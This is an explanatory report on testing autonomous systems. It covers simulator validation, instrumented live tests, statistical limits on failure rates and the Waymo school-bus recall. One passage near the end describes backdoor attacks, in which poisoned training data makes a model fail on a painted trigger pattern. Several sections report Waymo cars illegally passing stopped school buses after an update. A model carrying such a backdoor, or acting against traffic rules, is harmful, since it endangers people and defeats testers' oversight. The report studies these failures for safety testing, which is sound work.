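Testers can validate a simulator by checking whether the driving system makes the same mistakes in it as in reality. They can reconstruct a recorded drive, render it from the original camera positions, and run the detector on both the real and the rendered images. They need to compare the results for individual images as well as the averages. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 real images and 50 of the matching rendered ones. The miss rates are the same, but if only ten of the misses occur in the same images, the simulator is a poor guide to which situations are dangerous.

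This comparison covers only places where the recording car went, but testers mainly need a simulator for places it didn't go. To check some of those, they can record a second drive along another lane, build the reconstruction from one drive, render the views from the other, and compare them with the images recorded there.

The simulated car's motion needs checking too. In the earlier example of the pedestrian missed for one second, the car braked at 6 metres per second squared and stopped a few centimetres short of her. If the simulator overestimated the braking by 5%, the simulated car would stop about 0.8 metres earlier. The simulator would then show a safe stop even if the detector missed her for another 0.05 seconds, a delay that would make the real car hit her. Testers can find such errors by comparing simulated stopping distances with those from a few runs on a test track, whereas comparing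 collision rates would take many more runs.

Published comparisons are often partial. With typical EMPERROR output, the planner's collision rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the rate with real detector output, but this comparison used object lists in open loop, and the collisions may have occurred in different scenes. Theocharous and colleagues found that SparseDrive detected the dangerous vehicle within 35 metres 96.3% of the time in their own scenes and 93.5% in NeuroNCAP, while UniAD did so 95.4% and 91.5% of the time. Both sets of images are rendered, so the difference of 3 to 4 points is between two simulators. The gains in closed-loop driving in *CriticalScenes* and *Beyond the Benchmark* also come from simulators, with no matching drives on real roads.

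A simulator also has to reproduce the particular car's sensors. When *Beyond the Benchmark* ran a published detector on a car with five cameras, the detector's average precision for vehicles was 0.041, even though it had the correct camera positions and angles. Adjusting for differences in the cameras' optics, height and frame rate raised the precision to 0.420 without retraining. A simulated test with the original cameras would have been a poor guide to the detector's performance on the new car.

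In their 2021 review, Hoss and colleagues still considered real-world perception tests pivotal because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Reconstructed images have since become much more realistic, but testers still need real data to find out how realistic they are.

### Errors that come from the simulator

A rendered image can contain artefacts that were absent from the detector's training data. In the reconstructions that Theocharous and colleagues used, moving a vehicle to a new position could distort it or leave parts of the image missing. A second neural network repaired many of these faults, but people still had to look for severe ones that the automatic checks missed. An artefact can make a detector miss a vehicle that it would detect on a real road, so the planner appears worse than it is. It can also make the vehicle unusually easy to detect,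 which hides a real weakness.

Simulated road users may not react to the car. In the generated emergencies, the dangerous vehicle follows a fixed path, and the surrounding traffic generally keeps its recorded motion. If a closed-loop test used such a vehicle, the car might avoid a collision only because it had slowed for another reason and reached the meeting point late. A car that braked correctly might be hit from behind by a vehicle whose real driver would have stopped. Testers can use models of road users that respond to the car, but these models can also be wrong. For example, if simulated drivers always make room, a planner that cuts in dangerously will look safe.

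Generative simulators have their own compounding errors, because they predict each new image partly from images they have produced. *Beyond the Benchmark* limits each event to four seconds to keep the images undistorted. A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time, which is enough to test an emergency stop but not a small steering bias that takes a minute to matter.

A generative simulator could also lose a pedestrian from one image to the next. The detector would then correctly report an empty road, and the car would drive through the place where she had been. Testers who checked for collisions only in the generated images would count the run as safe, so the simulator needs a separate record of every road user's position.

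## Instrumented tests with real equipment and people

A test with real boats, cars and operators avoids many of a simulator's errors, but it may show only that something went wrong. If a patrol boat arrives at an empty patch of sea, the fault could lie with the radar, the fusion software, the recommender or the duty officer. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that when a machine perceives, reasons and selects an action, testers can't tell from its behaviour alone which step failed. Their examples include the Tempe crash, which had happened three months earlier and was still unexplained. The NTSB later worked out the sequence of changing labels and predicted paths from data the car had recorded.

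An instrumented test environment records the true state of the world and the messages between components, all timed by one clock. Testers can use this record to follow an error from one component to the next, then change one item and run the same events again.

### What to record

| Record | Example from a coastguard test | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Positions from a satellite-navigation logger on every boat | Whether a track was wrong, and by how much |
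| Sensor input | Raw radar echoes and camera images | Whether the sensor picked up the boat at all |
| Messages between components | Each track, with its confidence, original source and time of observation | Where a false statement first appeared |
| The operator's view and actions | The ranked list on her screen, each record she opened, each call she made | Whether she had the information to notice the error |
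| Versions and settings | Software versions, cut-offs, random seeds | Whether a second run tests the same system |

The true positions have to come from equipment outside the tested system. If testers took them from the fused tracks, every track would appear correct.

The single clock matters because a small difference between clocks can look like a perception error. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and its logger's clock runs half a second ahead of the radar's, a perfect track will seem to be 50 metres off. Clock errors can also reverse the order in which events appear in the logs. Suppose one computer logs an alert at 11:31:19 and another logs the officer's approval at 11:31:21. If the clocks may differ by three seconds, testers can't tell whether she ignored the alert or approved the option before it appeared.

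The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "cognitive instrumentation", or logging a system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that lead to its decisions. Testers can then distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels is about 6.2 megabytes, so five cameras that each take ten images a second produce about 1.1 terabytes an hour. Testers can compress the images or keep only those around an incident, but they may lose the beginning of a failure that developed slowly.

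Logging can also change the system under test, for example by delaying a detector's output by a tenth of a second. Sparrow and colleagues add that military vehicles often have little space, weight or power to spare for recorders. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend building recording into the system from the start, which would let testers collect data from ordinary exercises and missions as well as special tests. Both papers come from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

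### Following one stale record

Suppose a coastguard wants to test how an out-of-date report affects its chain of connected systems. A small open boat, with test staff and a position logger on board, drifts at 2 knots. A patrol aircraft reports the boat's position at 10:00, and a coastal radar last detects it at 11:20. At 11:30, the testers resend the aircraft's 10:00 report through the port's computer system. By then, the boat has drifted 5.6 kilometres from the reported position.

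The table compares the log of that run with a replay in which the testers have corrected only the time attached to the report.

| Time | Component | Original run | Replay with the correct time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30:00 | Port's system | Forwards the report as an 11:30 observation | Forwards the report as a 10:00 observation |
| 11:30:02 | Fusion software | Moves the track back to the 10:00 position | Keeps the radar's 11:20 position |
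| 11:30:05 | Recommender | Ranks the southern patrol boat first | Ranks the northern patrol boat first |
| 11:31:20 | Duty officer | Sends the southern boat without opening the report | – |

The port's system caused the error by replacing the observation time with the forwarding time. The fusion software and the recommender processed the information they received as designed. Neither could have detected the mistake from that message, although a plausibility check might have flagged the track's sudden jump of almost 5 kilometres.

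To check for other routes, the testers can then leave the port's message wrong but correct the fused track before it reaches the recommender. If the recommender still ranks the southern boat first, the stale position must have reached it another way, perhaps through a copy in the navy's records.

One pair of runs is enough only if the software always gives the same output for the same input. A language-model recommender may change its ranking by chance, so the testers would need to run it many times with each report time. If it ranked the southern boat first in 92 of 100 runs with the wrong time and in 15 of 100 with the correct one, the stale report would account for most, but not all, of the wrong rankings.

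The duty officer can't decide afresh in a second run because she remembers the first, so the testers can give the two versions of the report to different officers instead. If eight of ten officers given the stale report sent the wrong boat, compared with one of ten given the corrected report, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could plausibly explain a difference of four to one.

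The recording also becomes useless once the replay leads to a different action. In the corrected replay, the northern boat should be moving, but the recorded radar data show the southern boat moving. To learn whether the northern boat would have found the drifting boat, the testers need a simulator or another live run.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows another limit of such comparisons. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child near her school on 23 January 2026 when she ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle, and that she had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. The comparison varies the driver's response once the child appears but apparently not the approach speed,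 and a careful person might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed.

### Mixing real and simulated participants

The Department of Defense recommends live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment with simulation. Live participants are real people and machines in real places. In a coastguard test, they could be two patrol boats, their crews and the duty officer at her usual desk. A virtual participant is typically a person operating simulated equipment, such as a helicopter pilot in a flight simulator. Constructive participants exist only as computer models. They could include 60 merchant ships, since a coastguard can't hire that many real ones for an afternoon. All of the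 participants appear on the same shared picture.

Mixing live and simulated objects has a weakness when the test is whether people catch stale or false tracks. The crew of a real boat can't see a simulated yacht, so if the officer asks them to look for one, the testers have to supply the answer by radio. The check that might expose a false track is then scripted. In these tests, the disputed object should therefore be live, or its reported position should be a real patch of empty sea that the crew can check.

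The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive participants and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. For aircraft software, developers might move from a computer model to a small drone, then to the X-62A, a modified fighter, and finally to the intended aircraft. Developers can then find problems while they are cheap to fix. However, a perception error that is harmless on a slow drone may matter on a fighter.

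Live tests also need protection against the failures they are meant to find. The guidebook recommends a backup program that takes over when the system nears an unsafe state, much as in the Simplex design. Testers can then try more dangerous situations, but the takeover stops the cascade early. They need to log the commands the tested software keeps sending after the takeover, or they won't know whether it would have recovered by itself.

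Some combat scenarios are too dangerous or expensive to stage on an open range. For the F-35 fighter, testers can evaluate them in the Joint Simulation Environment, which Schmidt, Guertin and Robert discuss in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. Schmidt and colleagues consider it an essential achievement but also a cautionary example, because it was so hard to build a simulation that decision-makers could trust. They conclude that simulation cannot yet fully replace real trials.

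Porter and colleagues suggest a different approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Like a hospital training a junior doctor, the military would first release only the least risky function, under supervision. During exercises and missions, the system would record what its riskier functions would have done. This tests those functions only in open loop, so it could reveal an obviously bad choice but not a small error that grows through feedback.

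### Operators at a realistic pace

Sparrow and colleagues recommend that early experiments include actual operators or people very like them, because how well a person and a machine perform together depends on when and how they interact. An officer with an afternoon to study one recommendation may catch an error she would miss on a busy night.

Suppose an officer needs 15 seconds to read and accept an option, and another 90 seconds to open the original radar and camera data. If a recommendation arrives every two minutes, she can check the data for every one. If one arrives every minute, she can check at most half, since 15 + 0.5 × 90 = 60 seconds. Even if officers catch every stale record in a test at the slower pace, that result is weak evidence of how many they would catch at the faster one.

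Errors should also be about as rare in the test as in normal work, because an officer who finds three false tracks in her first hour will start to look for more. But with one recommendation a minute and errors in 1% of them, an eight-hour shift contains only about five errors, so observing 100 would take 21 shifts. Testers may have to plant errors more often and accept that the results will probably make officers seem more alert than they usually are.

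### Seven school buses in a car park

Waymo and the school district in Austin, Texas, held a live test in early December 2025. The district had reported Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the violations had continued after Waymo updated its software in November. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. District staff carried out Waymo's requests for four hours.

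Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport department, said Waymo cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Waymo did not respond to the publication's questions, and the article does not include the number of runs or their results.

Using seven kinds of bus helps test whether a detector recognises different lights and stop arms. But a car park doesn't reproduce several lanes of impatient drivers, and the published account doesn't suggest that Waymo's remote staff took part. A test of the car alone could not have revealed the failure in Austin on 12 January 2026, when the car stopped correctly and then drove on after a remote agent gave a wrong answer.

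The session was also too short to measure a rare fault. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the session would have included 240 runs. If the cars failed in one of every 1,600 encounters, they would have had an 86% chance of completing all 240 runs without a failure. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Blad. At 2,000 encounters a week, the same failure rate would mean about five violations a month.

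### What 3,000 runs without a failure can show

If p is the probability of failure in one run, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit at 95% confidence, testers find the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test of 3,000 runs without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

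A limit of 1 in a million would require three million runs without a failure. At ten minutes per run, one test site would need 57 years.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose testers repeat 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the system nearly always does the same thing when a scenario is repeated. The 3,000 runs then provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit is about 9.5%. Testing ten copies of the system doesn't help much either. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way.

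Even with independent runs, the limit applies only to the mix of situations tested. If fog makes up 1% of the test but 20% of the winter in which the coastguard uses the system, the real failure rate could be much higher. Sparrow and colleagues argue that statistical sampling can't solve this problem for complex autonomous systems, because testers probably won't know how often each situation will occur.

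Sparrow and colleagues note that armed forces face a similar difficulty with explosives. The accepted probability of a catastrophic failure is typically below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million, which is too low to confirm by testing, so engineers rely on analysis. They recommend a comparable argument for autonomous systems that combines every available kind of evidence. The Department of Defense calls this an assurance case, in which engineers break a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

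For example, a coastguard might claim that a stale report will almost never send a boat to the wrong place, because the fusion software checks the report's age, the recommender warns about old data, and the officer checks the warning. Testing each safeguard about 300 times without a failure would put its failure rate below 1 in 100. If the safeguards failed independently, all three would fail together less than about once in a million stale reports. The testers would then need about 900 runs, instead of the three million needed to show this by testing all three together.

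The weakness is the assumption that the three safeguards fail independently. If the port's system gives an old report a new timestamp, the age check will pass it, the recommender won't warn about it, and the officer will have no warning to check. The real failure rate for such reports could then be close to 100%. The test with the stale report reveals that all three safeguards depend on the timestamp, which separate tests of each could miss.

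### Owners, updates and adversaries

In a system of systems, testers may not have permission to record the messages they need. Porter and colleagues report that companies' proprietary claims had already turned several otherwise transparent military systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend that the government secure rights to decision software and the data it produces. They also want regular joint exercises, live and in simulation, in which people and separately developed systems operate together, because some behaviour appears only when the systems interact.

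An annual exercise would have trouble keeping up with updates. If five owners each update their system once a month at unrelated times, some part of the combined system changes every six days on average, so the configuration that passed the exercise might be gone within a week.

Repeating the whole test after every update would also be slow. At ten minutes per run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, so weekly updates would need three test sites running day and night. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a warship that received new combat software at sea in 2024. They also cite a 2024 Defense Science Board study, which found that the gap between the release of new military technology and its testing was growing.

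Schmidt and colleagues propose counting results from development tests towards the later tests under operational conditions. This would save many runs, but engineers have to decide which earlier results are still valid after an update. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, notes that even a sensor software update can change the data a model receives. The model may then become less accurate even though nobody has changed it.

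The statistical limits are much less useful against an adversary. A failure that happens in one of 10,000 ordinary situations may seem acceptable, but an opponent who discovers the cause can create that situation repeatedly. The National Academies' committee describes backdoor attacks, in which someone alters the training data so that a particular signal, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle, makes the model fail. Testers can't try every possible signal. The committee suggests deliberately making the model fail and checking whether a separate monitor detects the failure, which is a form of fault injection.

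Porter and colleagues would also measure how quickly each side adapts. Suppose an opponent needs 20 days to find a new weakness after each fix, and the defender needs 30 days to discover and repair it. The system is then vulnerable for 30 of every 50 days, or 60% of the time. If the defender needs only five days, the system is vulnerable 20% of the time.

### Official guidance and present practice

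The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the National Academies, already requires testing in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The director of operational testing evaluates whether the weapons that the office oversees have met the standards for such testing.

The 2025 guidebook gives much more detail about methods, but it doesn't cover human decision aids that take no physical action themselves, such as a command-and-control recommender that only ranks options for an officer. Other guidance may apply to such software, and many of the guidebook's methods would work for it. Still, the exclusion is hard to justify when the concern is cascading failures, because a wrong recommendation can send a boat or a missile to the wrong place just as a wrong autonomous decision can.

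The guidebook's advice on testing paths to failure also concentrates on faults that software can often detect, such as invalid input, broken network connections and crashes. A stale record, by contrast, has a valid format and arrives over a working connection. The guidebook does recommend a test interface for altering sensor readings and other inputs. Testers could use it to insert a well-formed false message, but they would have to think of doing so.

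Tools for recording machine decision-making have been slow to appear. Sparrow and colleagues called for them in 2018, and Porter and colleagues called for built-in recording in 2020. Five years later, the guidebook still stated that resources for cognitive instrumentation were lacking and instead referred readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI.

The Pentagon has also had trouble finding out which systems need such tests. According to Porter and colleagues, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked procurement programmes to report whether they used AI. None replied, although the center's own count of programmes using AI was several hundred. Porter and colleagues suggest budgetary or political concerns may have played a part. The episode dates from 2019 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well the Pentagon tracks AI now.

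### The Waymo recall

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault that led to its school-bus recall arose when an update to one part of the driving system changed the behaviour of another. The cars' existing function for not blocking buses and other priority vehicles had not caused this problem before the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

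The function had apparently not changed, so engineers might reasonably have expected its old test results to remain valid. Replaying earlier school-bus encounters with only the prediction method changed could have exposed the problem, if the new predictions differed for at least one bus.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an evaluation of an estimated 2,000 vehicles on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported 12 related citations but no collisions.

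The new software makes a car prioritise staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over moving out of another vehicle's way. This should prevent the error whatever prediction caused it, but only if the car recognises that the signals are active.

Violations continued after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December. The district counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, while Blad gives 23 later that month. In a 20 November memo, the district complained of five violations after Waymo's 5 November letter about the fix. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

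On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to find the causes of the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but gave no count. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

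A query doesn't establish that the fix failed. The update could have greatly reduced the frequency of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, 20 incidents in the 12 weeks before the update and 25 in the following 50 weeks would mean a fall from about 1.7 a week to 0.5. According to Waymo's report, the last citation linked to the original fault was dated 14 November, so later incidents may have had other causes, as the one with the remote agent did. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't necessarily issue a citation for every violation.

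Waymo could help separate these explanations by replaying the cars' logs from each later incident with one correction, telling the software that the bus's signals were active. If the car then stayed stopped, the failure probably came from recognising the signals or from a remote agent's answer. If it still drove on, the fix would have missed a case.
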